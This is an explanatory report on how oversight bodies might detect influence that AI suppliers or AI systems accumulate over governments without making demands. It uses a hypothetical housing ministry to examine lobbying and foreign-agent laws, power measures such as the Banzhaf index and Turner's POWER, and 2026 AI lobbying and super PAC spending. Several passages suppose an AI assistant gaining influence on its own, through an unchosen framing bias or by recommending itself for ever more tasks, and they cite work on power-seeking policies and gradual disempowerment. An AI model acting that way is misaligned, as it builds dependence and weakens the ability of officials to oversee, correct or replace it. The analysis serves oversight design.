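# Detecting influence that AI systems or their operators build up without making demands

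## What is influence without demands, and why do the usual checks miss it?

Most democracies have rules for people who try to sway the government. Lobbyists register, agents of foreign states disclose whom they work for, and courts punish officials who take bribes. These rules are poorly suited to artificial intelligence (AI), because a company that supplies an AI system, or possibly the system itself, may come to shape what a government does without asking it for anything.

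A hypothetical ministry of housing with 3,000 staff buys one company's AI assistant, at first to draft letters and briefings. In the second year, officials also use it to search the ministry's files. By the third, it sorts applications for housing support and proposes a decision on each. The company won the contract in open competition and charges its list price. It gives no money to any party, never asks to see the minister and has no public position on housing. After three years, nobody in the ministry writes a policy paper without the assistant, and the younger officials have never started a briefing without it. The old search system has fallen out of use, and the archivists have retired. Then the company releases a routine update, and the assistant's summaries of public consultations begin to list objections about cost ahead of complaints about fairness. Over the next year, the ministry's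 proposals become cheaper and somewhat harsher, an effect the company did not plan and may never learn about.

The company nevertheless has influence over housing policy. *Influence* means the degree to which an outcome would differ if the influencer acted differently, whether or not the influencer wants anything. To measure the company's influence, one would compare the proposals that followed the update with those the ministry would have made without it. If a different default setting would have changed the proposals, the company had influence over them even before it changed the setting. Dependence, by contrast, is how much the ministry would lose, and for how long, if the company withdrew the assistant. The ministry also depends on its electricity supplier, but that supplier could affect a briefing only by cutting the power, which everyone would notice.

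*Demand-free influence* is influence that grows without any request, threat or public campaign by whoever gains it. Plenty of AI-related influence does not fit this definition. AI developers and wealthy individuals in the industry gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 US midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). They gave openly, to elect candidates who favour their policies.

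An *operator* is the company, state or person who builds, sells or directs an AI system. An *oversight body* is any public or independent institution whose job is to check power, such as an audit office, a regulator, a lobbying registrar, a parliamentary committee or an AI safety institute. *Lock-in* is a state in which the dependent party can no longer leave a supplier without more expense or disruption than it would accept. *Normal adoption* is growing use of a useful technology by users who can still leave it in practice. It is not yet clear whether the ministry's situation is lock-in or normal adoption.

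### Three ways the same hold can arise

An operator may build influence on purpose and stay quiet about it. Suppose the company had priced the assistant below cost, encouraged the ministry to retire its old systems, and then waited. The economist Albert Hirschman described this pattern in 1945 for trade between states. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, summarises his argument that a large state steers commerce towards smaller partners and later exploits the dependence this creates. In Hirschman's account, the demand comes only once refusing has become difficult, so an oversight body that waits for a demand learns of the problem late.

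The AI system can also gain the influence itself. The assistant might have a settled leaning in how it frames questions, one that the company never chose and cannot easily see, and that leaning would reach every paper the ministry writes. The assistant might also recommend itself for more and more tasks. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI as a centre of power alongside the state, enterprises and the people, and locates its most visible power today in knowledge and public narrative. One can doubt that software belongs on that list, but the definition of influence does not settle the matter or need to, since it depends only on whether the outcome would differ if the system behaved differently. Still, much of what looks like a system's own power may be its owner's. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that AI can alter relations of power without acting independently, by extending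 the reach of whoever controls it.

The build-up may also be unintended, as in the ministry's story as told. Each office adopted the assistant because it saved time, and each decision was sensible when it was made. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, includes a larger version of this scenario, in which people delegate more and more decisions to tools owned by the top two AI companies, lose some of their ability to think critically, and so increase the owners' de facto influence. If this goes far enough, it becomes what Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call gradual disempowerment.

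For years, the quiet operator, the influential system and the unintended build-up could produce the same contract, the same usage figures and the same absence of demands. One can also turn into another, as when a company that never sought influence over the ministry notices in the fourth year that it has it. But a quiet operator calls for an investigation, a leaning in the system for technical tests, and an unintended build-up mainly for different purchasing and staffing.

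### What sets off the existing checks

The main checks on political influence each wait for a particular kind of event.

| Check | What sets it off | What stays outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US lobbying register | A paid individual makes more than one contact with a covered official and spends at least 20% of the client's time on lobbying | Software output, most contact with career staff, communications that a federal contract requires |
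| EU Transparency Register | Activity with the objective of influencing EU policy or decisions | Submissions under a procurement contract, answers to specific requests, effects that nobody aimed at |
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) | Political or related work at a foreign principal's order, request, direction or control | Domestic companies acting for themselves, nonpolitical commerce |
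| UK Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS), political tier | A foreign power directs someone to carry out political influence activities in the UK | A power to direct that the foreign state does not use, companies acting for themselves |
| Platform searches for covert campaigns | Coordination that relies on fake accounts | A system that answers openly under its own name |
| Bribery law | An improper exchange of some advantage for official conduct | Ordinary payment for a useful service |

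If the ministry were in Washington, its assistant would not be a lobbyist under U.S. law. The U.S. Code defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client employs or retains for pay, and the assistant is neither an individual nor paid. The Code defines a lobbying contact as a communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about such matters as legislation, regulations, federal programmes and contracts. Most of the people who read the assistant's drafts would not be covered officials. In the executive branch, these are chiefly the President and Vice President, their staff, the top five executive ranks, generals and admirals, and political appointees in policy posts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) excludes members of the Senior Executive Service, the top managers below the appointees, unless they also fall into one of those groups.

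Even when a draft reaches a covered official, two exceptions can keep it from counting as a lobbying contact. The Code exempts written information that the official has specifically requested and any communication that a federal contract compels. An assistant does little except answer requests under a contract. The House guidance gives the example of a contractor who provides an agency with continuing technical assistance, and whose technical communications with covered officials are therefore not lobbying contacts. This rule is reasonable, since an agency that buys technical help has to be able to talk to the people who provide it. However, the contractor's attempts to influence policy or win a new contract still count. A sales team that pressed for renewal could bring the company onto the register if its in-house lobbying costs passed $16,000 in a quarter. (For an outside lobbying firm,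 the threshold is $3,500 of income from the client. Both figures date from January 2025, and the law next adjusts them in January 2029.) The register would then show the sales effort but not the briefings.

If the ministry were in Brussels, the EU's register could still miss influence built up without demands. The register has operated under its present agreement since July 2021. EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* cover influencing activity through any channel, by a person or group of any legal form, but only if the activity aims to influence policy or decisions. They exempt submissions under a procurement contract and replies to direct, specific requests for facts, data or expertise. Registration is formally voluntary, although European Commissioners may meet only registered interest representatives. Registrants supply the information themselves.

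Foreign-agent laws depend on who gives the orders. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 applies to people who act in the United States for a "foreign principal", including foreign companies and individuals as well as governments. Its definition of political activity, as given on the U.S. Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act* page, includes anything a person *believes* will influence US policy, as well as anything meant to. An American subsidiary that knew its foreign parent's AI assistant was influencing a government department's policy might therefore come close to being covered. However, the Act exempts private, nonpolitical activity that furthers genuine trade, and most people would describe selling software that way.

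Influence without demands is also hard to prove. Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules* lists contract language, reporting lines, payments and emails as the usual evidence of agency. It also cites a court's finding that common personnel, shared facilities and a coincidence in views did not make someone an agent. If an assistant's drafts suited a foreign government, an investigator might be able to find only a coincidence in views.

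FARA's enforcement and regulations are both unsettled. In February 2025 the then Attorney General, Pam Bondi, issued a memorandum that, according to FARA.us, appeared to pause most enforcement. Some prosecutions continued, and in May 2026 a Miami jury convicted the former congressman David Rivera of FARA offences. That August the Justice Department announced that it was considering a final rule to revise the regulations, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). The department expects the rule to widen exemptions that corporations and law firms commonly use, but it gave no publication date. In September it reminded the public of the penalties for failing to register. *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the reminder followed a year of relatively limited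 enforcement. If the exemptions do widen, a commercial AI supplier will probably be further from FARA's reach.

The British scheme, mandatory since October 2025, is more explicit about what it covers. The Home Office's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025) defines a direction as an order or instruction that the recipient is obliged to follow, formally or informally. A request can qualify if it comes with a benefit, a threat or some authority over the recipient. The scheme applies only when a foreign power actually directs a company, not when it merely has the ability or right to do so, and therefore leaves out influence that exists but has not yet been used. Providing services can count as a political influence activity, so supplying an AI assistant could fall under the scheme, but only if a foreign power directed it and the purpose was to influence, say, a minister's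 decision. Foreign state ownership alone does not make a company a foreign power.

FIRS also has an enhanced tier, which applies whatever the purpose of the activity. DLA Piper's *Westminster Watch* (2026) explains that this tier covers all activities in the UK, including commercial ones, directed by a specified foreign power or a specified body it controls. If the Russian government directed a firm to sell an AI assistant in London, the firm would have to register regardless of the aim of the sale. This tier comes closer than the other rules to covering the ministry's situation, but it still requires a direction. As of March 2026, it applied only to Russia and Iran, and the UK government was considering adding some Chinese state-linked bodies.

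On social media, Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy targets groups that work together to sway public debate for a strategic goal and rely mainly on fake accounts. Meta has reported taking down more than 200 networks since 2017, a total that includes cyber espionage, mass reporting and brigading (groups that gang up on a target) as well as covert influence operations. An AI assistant that gives millions of people similar answers may well move opinion in one direction, but it does so under its own name, in private conversations that users start, so there is no false identity to expose.

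Bribery law requires an exchange. The law is still in use, and Reed (2026), in *Report from the Independent Review into Countering Foreign Financial Influence*, pointed to the November 2025 sentencing of Nathan Gill, a former Member of the European Parliament, for bribery. In the housing ministry's case, money flows the other way, with the ministry paying the company list price for work it wants done.

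How much these gaps matter depends on how the influence arose. When an operator builds influence quietly, there is a purpose, and several of the rules would apply if anyone could prove it, so the main problem is a lack of evidence. When the AI system itself holds the influence, the law doesn't cover it. FARA, for example, defines a "person" as an individual or some combination of individuals. When the influence builds up unintentionally, an investigator could read every email in the company and still find no purpose, direction or exchange.

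### A condition rather than an offence

Almost everyone who supplies something useful has some influence without making demands, including national statistics offices and publishers of standard textbooks. This makes it hard for legislators to close the gap by requiring such influence to be registered, or by banning it. A supplier accused of having too much could comply only by making its product worse or persuading customers to use it less.

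Existing oversight bodies do not treat influence as a wrong in itself either. The Home Office tells those who register under FIRS that registration does not make an arrangement illegitimate. The EU Transparency Register describes contact with interest groups as a legitimate and necessary part of making decisions. *The Rycroft Review* (2026), from the UK's Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, examined hostile foreign money in British politics, yet it holds that the country's democracy has benefited from good ideas and positive influence from overseas. It also found it difficult to establish how much impact foreign interference had had. The effects of influence are unlikely to be easier to establish when there are no hostile states or payments to look for.

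So an oversight body that wants to find influence built up without demands has to measure it as a condition, much as a bank supervisor measures a bank's capital without accusing its directors of anything. Unlike an offence, which has a culprit and a date, a condition has a level that may be rising or falling, and the body can respond to it without blaming anyone, for instance by telling the ministry to keep a second supplier ready. A high level does not prove harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reasonably argues that concentrated power alone does not establish a catastrophe or a permanent loss of control, and that anyone who predicts one must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the means of correction fail.

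*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that concentrated power is most problematic when the people it affects cannot understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change providers or obtain review, and that it is not enough for a rival product to be theoretically available. Suppose a second housing ministry uses the same assistant as heavily as the first, but keeps a team that can write briefings unaided and runs its casework on another system for two weeks each year. The two ministries would have the same usage figures, but only the second would have evidence that it could stop using the assistant.

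## How can influence be measured when nobody knows what its holder wants?

Political scientists have tried for decades to measure how much influence interest groups have over governments. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) defines influence as most of them do, as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. This definition works for a farm lobby that publicly calls for higher subsidies, but not for the company behind the housing ministry's AI assistant, which has no preference about housing to compare with the ministry's decisions.

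### The three standard methods

*Preference attainment* compares what a group wanted with what it got. In one version that Dür describes, Schneider and Baltz studied 15 legislative proposals from the European Commission. For each proposal they recorded the position a national ministry started with, the position the country ended up with and the outcome each interest group would have liked best. They then calculated how much closer the country had moved to the group:

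influence = |g − m₀| − |g − m₁|

Here g is the group's ideal outcome, m₀ is the ministry's starting position and m₁ is the country's final position. Suppose a tenants' association wants housing support at 80 on a 100-point scale of generosity, and the ministry moves from 40 to 55. The distance between the association's ideal and the ministry's position shrinks from 40 to 25, so by the formula the association's influence is 15 points. Something else may have caused the move, and Dür considers it difficult to rule out every other explanation.

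The method can detect influence even if nobody sees any lobbying, because influence should affect the outcome whichever route it took. It would be ideal for detecting influence built up without demands, but the formula needs a value for g, the holder's aim. Researchers sometimes infer this from a group's economic interests, such as by assuming that exporters want freer trade. The safest assumption about an AI supplier is that it wants to keep its contract, but we can't infer from this whether it wants harsher housing proposals. Inferring the aim from the outcome is worse, because almost any outcome suits some conceivable aim, so the supplier would always appear to have succeeded.

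Researchers have looked for influence without lobbying by measuring preference attainment, the extent to which groups get the policies they want. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) uses a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic. Larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. Business groups and economically important sectors also reported doing better on Covid policy. The results reflect leaders' perceptions, and large organisations may want things that governments would have done anyway, but the pattern is what one would expect if officials favoured some interests without being asked. However, the leaders could answer only because they knew what their organisations wanted.

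*Process tracing* means following a decision through documents and interviews to see who caused what. Maria Green Cowles used it to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists helped bring about the Single European Act. She relied on the group's access to decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing. Dür warns that investigators who cannot find one link in the causal chain may conclude there was no influence. In the housing ministry, an investigator could at least compare the assistant's drafts with the final papers. This would show which sentences came from the software, but not which options officials never considered because no draft contained them.

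The *reputational* method, which Dür calls attributed influence, is to ask insiders who has influence. It is cheap and can cover every channel of influence at once, but it measures perceptions. In European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the power of non-governmental organisations. Outside experts may just repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful. And officials who haven't noticed that cost now comes ahead of fairness in their consultation summaries cannot report the change in a survey.

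Dür expects process tracing to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it, and he suggests combining methods to correct the biases. This is sensible advice for studying lobbies. But when a supplier's aims are unknown, an investigator has no preference to compare with outcomes and probably no attempt at influence to trace, and informants may not know that anything has changed.

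### Influence through expectation

Officials who expect a powerful party to object often change their plans before it has done anything. In the 1930s, the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. His example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior British Foreign Office official, who said that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich pointed out that officials deliberated almost daily about how Parliament and the public would react, and so avoided having to reverse course. He proposed that a single known reversal is a sign of much wider influence by whoever caused it. Dür gives a more recent example: the European Commission is likely to anticipate how farm lobbies will react to any reform of the EU's Common Agricultural Policy. The lobbies may therefore have little need to act.

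In the housing ministry, an official might drop a plan to move half the casework to a rival system because she expects the company to respond with worse support. A process tracer would find no email, and nobody outside her office would know the plan had existed.

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, describe two ways of misreading influence. The first is to miss it when someone grudgingly conforms to what he wrongly thinks another party wants. An official who rejects a rival system because he wrongly thinks the company would mind has still been influenced by the company, since a public assurance from it would have changed his decision. The second is to see influence where there is none. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will have a high success rate but little or no power over Congress. Similarly, if a ministry accepts 95% of its assistant's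 drafts, that rate alone doesn't show whether the ministry is following the assistant or the assistant has become good at writing what the ministry already thinks.

Bachrach and Baratz are better known for the idea of *nondecision-making*, the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Earlier researchers had counted who won contested decisions, a method that misses issues that never reach a vote. But Bachrach and Baratz define power strictly. Two parties must be in conflict, and one must comply because it fears a penalty. The housing supplier has threatened nobody, so in their terms it has at most influence.

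They also needed some sign of conflict, at least a grievance that had gone unheard. In *Power*, first published in 1974, Lukes (2021) objects that power can prevent grievances from forming by shaping what people want or think possible. He also drops the requirement that power be exercised intentionally. His main example is Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring Indiana cities with equal pollution and similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and was responsible for its prosperity, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. Gary also had a strong party organisation, so the company was not the only difference. According to Crenson, US Steel's reputation was enough to keep the issue off Gary's agenda for years. Its executives would agree with campaigners that air pollution was terrible, then do nothing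 to help or hinder them. Interviews with political leaders in 51 cities supported the broader claim that dirty air tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

The political scientist Nelson Polsby made the standard objection, which is that infinitely many things fail to happen in a city, and an outsider who picks out the ones that matter will probably pick those that suit his theory. Lukes replies that influence can exist even where it is hard to demonstrate, and he sets two conditions for demonstrating it. The investigator needs grounds for believing that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and must identify the mechanism that prevented them. In Gary, the investigator could safely assume that residents would rather not be poisoned, and used East Chicago as a comparison. Both conditions concern the people influenced and how the influence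 reached them, so an investigator could in principle meet both conditions without knowing what the influence's holder wants.

It is harder to say what the housing ministry would otherwise have thought. Officials can reasonably disagree about how much weight cost should have, so we can't assume a preference as we can assume that people in Gary preferred clean air. But if somebody has kept the previous version of the software, the ministry can make a comparison that wasn't possible in Gary. Officials could run the same consultation through both versions and compare the proposals that colleagues write from each summary. Lukes also recommends watching how people behave when the apparatus of power is removed or relaxed, as in Czechoslovakia in 1968. A week without the assistant would be a very small experiment of this kind.

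*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that Bachrach and Baratz fail to separate nondecisions caused by covert control from those caused by a general bias in the system. The objection is fair, and it matters a great deal to an investigator who has to decide whether a company kept an issue off the agenda on purpose, but less to an oversight body that wants to measure influence before asking how it arose.

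### Dependence as a measure of power

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, started from what the weaker party needs. He wrote the power of A over B as

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

so that A's power equals B's dependence on A. Dependence rises with how much B cares about the goals that A helps it to reach, and falls with how easily B could reach them elsewhere, once B has counted the cost of the alternatives. Emerson left the exact relationship to empirical research and proposed no units. The equation therefore helps to rank relationships and to identify what someone should measure, but it does not produce a score by itself.

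By this measure, the supplier has less power over the housing ministry that kept a team able to write briefings unaided than over the one that didn't, even if their usage is similar. We can conclude this without knowing what the supplier wants.

The company also depends on the ministry. It has far more reason to avoid offending a ministry that provides 40% of its revenue than one that provides 0.1%. Emerson calls the difference between the two parties' power a *power advantage*, and estimating it requires the supplier's accounts as well as the ministry's. He also lists four ways to reduce it. The ministry could place less value on what the assistant provides, perhaps by accepting slower briefings, or develop an alternative supplier. It could also make itself more valuable to the company, or form a coalition with other ministries so that the company cannot simply sell to another one.

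Emerson distinguishes all of these from *cost reduction*, in which the weaker party adjusts its values until complying no longer hurts. If officials come to see cheaper and harsher proposals as common sense, they will stop complaining about the assistant even though the ministry is just as dependent as before. Fewer complaints are therefore poor evidence that a supplier's influence has declined.

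### Counting who is critical

When several suppliers share the work, the Banzhaf index from voting theory can be used to measure each one's influence. The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed it in 1965 for bodies whose members have unequal numbers of votes. A member is *critical* to a winning group if the group would lose without that member. A member's index is the number of winning groups in which that member is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

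Suppose the housing ministry now divides its AI work among three suppliers, with A doing 50%, B 30% and C 20%. The ministry can function as long as at least 60% of the work keeps running.

| Suppliers still running | Work still running | Can the ministry function? | Critical suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | No | None |
| B | 30% | No | None |
| C | 20% | No | None |
| A and B | 80% | Yes | A, B |
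| A and C | 70% | Yes | A, C |
| B and C | 50% | No | None |
| A, B and C | 100% | Yes | A |

A is critical in three cases, and B and C in one each, so their shares of power are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. B does 50% more work than C but has no more power. Only A can halt the ministry by leaving alone, although B and C could halt it by leaving together.

Each supplier's power depends on how much of the work the ministry needs to keep running. An ordinary measure of market concentration would leave this out because it uses only the suppliers' shares. If the ministry needed 85% of the work, all three suppliers would have to stay. Each would then have power of 1/3, because any of them, even the smallest, could halt the ministry by leaving.

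The index can also stay the same when a supplier loses the power to stop the work alone. If the ministry learns to get by on 50% of the work, A no longer has that power, because B and C together are now enough. But the index is still 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, since it also counts cases in which other suppliers have already gone. Counting those cases deals with a puzzle Lukes raises about overlapping causes. When either of two causes would be sufficient, removing one makes no difference, so a simple test would find that neither matters. With a 50% minimum, the ministry could survive the loss of any one supplier, so removing them one at a time would give all three a score of zero. An oversight body should probably publish the index together with a list of the suppliers whose departure alone would stop the work.

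The arithmetic is easy, but the ministry would have to know each supplier's share of the work and its own real minimum, which few organisations discover before something breaks. Percentages also count all work as interchangeable, although C's 20% might include every emergency housing payment. Finally, the calculation assumes that the suppliers are independent. If B and C both rent the same underlying AI model, one decision by the model's developer could stop both, so the ministry in effect has two suppliers with 50% each, either of which can halt its work.

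### Averaging over possible goals

The Banzhaf index covers only what happens when a supplier leaves. A supplier that stays can do many other things, and their value to it depends on its goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, deal with unknown goals by averaging over a whole range of them. They treat power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and define it for an agent that moves between states by choosing actions:

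POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

A goal R assigns a reward to every state. V(s, R) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect under R if it starts in state s and always acts optimally. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent did not choose, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

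Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can choose which of two states to settle in, it takes the better one, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With three states to choose from, its POWER is 3/4.

An agent with no choices scores 1/2 because a fixed outcome suits some goals and frustrates others. To use the measure for influence, an oversight body would have to subtract what the supplier would get by doing nothing. Otherwise, it would credit the supplier with outcomes that would have happened anyway.

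A full calculation would require a list of everything the supplier could do and a model of how the ministry would respond, which nobody has. A rougher version seems feasible. Testers would receive twenty varied aims, such as cheaper proposals, more generous ones, slower decisions or a larger contract next year, and see how far they could advance each one by changing a copy of the assistant. The oversight body would then average the results. Turner and colleagues' main formula assumes an agent that always acts optimally, so testers with limited time would tend to underestimate the supplier's influence.

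Someone still has to choose which aims to consider, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this choice affects the answer. If the only goal considered is to be in the dead end, the dead end gets the highest possible score. To address this, they compare states whose options overlap. They prove that if one state offers a copy of every option in another, plus some more, it has at least as much POWER for most ways of distributing rewards. So if one supplier can do everything a rival can do and can also decide the order in which officials see cases, it should rank at least as high under most assumptions about what either of them wants. The theorem doesn't help to compare a supplier that drafts policy with one that pays out benefits, because neither can do everything the other can.

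### Measuring control in bits

*Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, does without goals altogether. It measures how much an agent's actions can determine what the agent's sensors later register:

empowerment = maximum over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is the agent's action or series of actions, and S′ is the later state. The mutual information I(A; S′) is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state, in bits. Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; S′) over p(a), the different ways the agent could choose its actions, so it is the capacity of a communication channel from actions to later states.

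An oversight body would use the ministry's proposals as the later state, whether or not the supplier ever sees them. If the supplier can choose between four settings and each reliably leads to a different kind of proposal, its empowerment is 2 bits. If all four lead to the same proposals, it is zero. Most real cases would lie in between. Suppose a "strict" setting leads to a strict decision 75% of the time and a "lenient" setting to a lenient one 75% of the time. Its empowerment is then only about 0.19 bits per decision, but over 10,000 applications, switching settings would change the number of strict decisions by about 5,000.

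To estimate this, testers need to run experiments that vary the settings on comparable cases and record what officials decide. Logs of ordinary use would not be enough if the supplier had never changed the settings, because they would not show what officials decide under different ones.

Empowerment is a flawed measure because it counts effects but ignores how much they matter. A supplier that can choose between 16 fonts for the ministry's letters has 4 bits of empowerment, while one that can choose only between approving all applications and refusing them all has 1 bit. Turner and colleagues report that their own measure gives intuitive answers in some situations where empowerment does not. An oversight body could avoid the font problem by recording only outcomes that matter, such as the share of applications refused. Deciding which outcomes matter is a value judgement, but it does not require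 knowing the supplier's aims. Lukes argues that no concept of power can avoid such judgements, because everyone affects everyone else all the time and someone has to decide which effects are significant.

### Is capacity the right thing to measure?

These measures describe what a supplier could do, and many suppliers will never do it. Emerson himself calls power a potential, observable only when one party makes a demand that the other resists. Bachrach and Baratz go further and warn against mistaking the instruments of power for power. They quote a 1963 account of the United States' dispute with France over European defence, which held that the strongest country in the Western alliance had remarkably little bargaining power within it. The United States could have withdrawn its nuclear protection, but that would have been a disaster for it too. An AI supplier may be in a similar position,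 because if it shut down a housing ministry, it might never sell to another government. For such a supplier, a Banzhaf score of 3/5 would overstate its usable power.

This argument is much weaker when the supplier can steer the ministry's work while continuing to provide the service. The company would lose almost nothing by changing the order of objections in a summary, and its other customers would have no reason to leave.

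Measures that ignore aims will also flag many harmless suppliers, such as the electricity company and the national statistics office, and people would soon ignore an oversight body that raised an alarm about each one. A safeguard still has to watch capacity, because aims are difficult to observe and can change quickly. Within a month, a company may get new owners, come under pressure from its government or release a model whose leanings nobody has checked, whereas the ministry may need years to build a second source of supply.

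## What do lobbying and political spending records reveal?

Companies that lobby the US government must report what they spend on it, and many that lobby the European Union also do. Journalists and watchdog groups examine the reports as soon as they are published, so outsiders can track lobbying more closely than most other kinds of influence. But lobbying consists of making requests, so these records don't directly show influence that builds up without requests. They do provide a baseline for open efforts to shape AI policy, and some quieter activities leave traces in related records.

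### What the filings contain

A company with its own lobbyists in Washington reports each quarter how much it spent, the lobbyists' names, the bills and subjects they worked on, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. It doesn't have to name the officials they met or say what they asked for. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). That list doesn't show whether either company wanted tighter or looser copyright law.

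Companies give the EU register an estimate of their annual lobbying costs, usually as a range, so the register wouldn't show a rise from one quarter to the next. However, European commissioners and senior officials publish their meetings with lobbyists, which gives researchers dates and names missing from the American filings.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) runs a separate disclosure system for election money in the United States. Much of the AI industry's election money in 2026 went to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates. Super PACs report their donors and payments, but these reports may not show where the money originally came from or who finally received it. Koltai (2026) explains in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that Public First Action, which favours stricter AI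 rules and funds three super PACs, is a type of nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. Anthropic has given it $40 million, which the public knows because Anthropic announced it.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) describes a complaint from the Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants stronger disclosure rules. The complaint alleges that two super PACs that oppose strict AI regulation, American Mission and Think Big, each sent over 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies. Both companies registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. If the complaint is right, the filings show that more than $10 million left the super PACs but do not show who made the advertisements.

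### The figures for 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 61% from a year earlier and 23% from the previous quarter, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that reviewed the new disclosures in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than any other big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

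Even these simple totals differ between sources. For the second quarter, Stan gives $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, for a total of $4.42 million. But POGO's percentages imply about $6.1 million for the same companies and quarter. One possible reason is that some counts include the separate reports filed by outside lobbying firms. Tracking a trend therefore requires a consistent counting method.

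Published totals for election money also differ because they measure different things. Campaign Legal Center's September figure of over $180 million is what the industry had given to super PACs and nonprofits. The two largest networks say they raised more than $200 million, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). AI super PACs spent much less on congressional races, $79 million across 68 seats, as Stan (2026) reported after the vote in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future, the larger network, still had just over $20 million in the bank. The $250 million figure in headlines includes the cryptocurrency industry, which accounted for about $170 million of it.

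This spending won few close races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general election was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The two networks had spent over $21 million in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, mostly on opposite sides. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

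Super PACs can make such results look better by choosing easy races. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC on which the AI groups modelled themselves, reported a success rate of about 92% to a newsletter. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

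### What spending on requests can reveal

Lobbying budgets mostly reflect how much is in dispute. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, according to an American Action Forum count cited by POGO. A company with 99 bills to follow will hire more lobbyists than one with five. The housing ministry's supplier could report no spending on housing policy.

Unspent cash is the one number in the election filings that comes close to measuring influence without demands. A legislator who knows a super PAC has $20 million in the bank may avoid provoking it, which is the kind of anticipated reaction Friedrich described. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune (2026) that policymakers may be afraid of angering an industry that will presumably spend again. White likewise attributes much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress to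 lawmakers' fear of them, and thinks the losses in November have weakened it.

Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, disagreed about how the money works, telling The Texas Tribune that the AI groups were backing people who already agreed with them rather than trying to change anyone's mind. If he is right, the money may change who sits in Congress but not how any given member votes. A researcher could test this among members who held their seats throughout, by comparing those who faced a well-funded AI super PAC in their state with similar members who did not. If fear of the spending affects votes, the first group's votes on AI should have shifted as the money arrived and shifted back after November.

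### Advertisements that leave out the subject

The Texas Tribune reported in April that most advertisements from the AI-funded super PACs of 2026 made no explicit reference to AI. Koltai, who analysed more than 300 online video campaigns, also found that they often did not mention it at all. Leading the Future funded one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for having fought back against Donald Trump's MAGA movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Super PACs on the Public First side also changed their tone about Trump to suit the audience.

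Between January and early September, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on ads that mentioned data centres, according to an analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Many of these ads presented data centres as an enemy, so AI-funded groups had good reason to avoid the subject.

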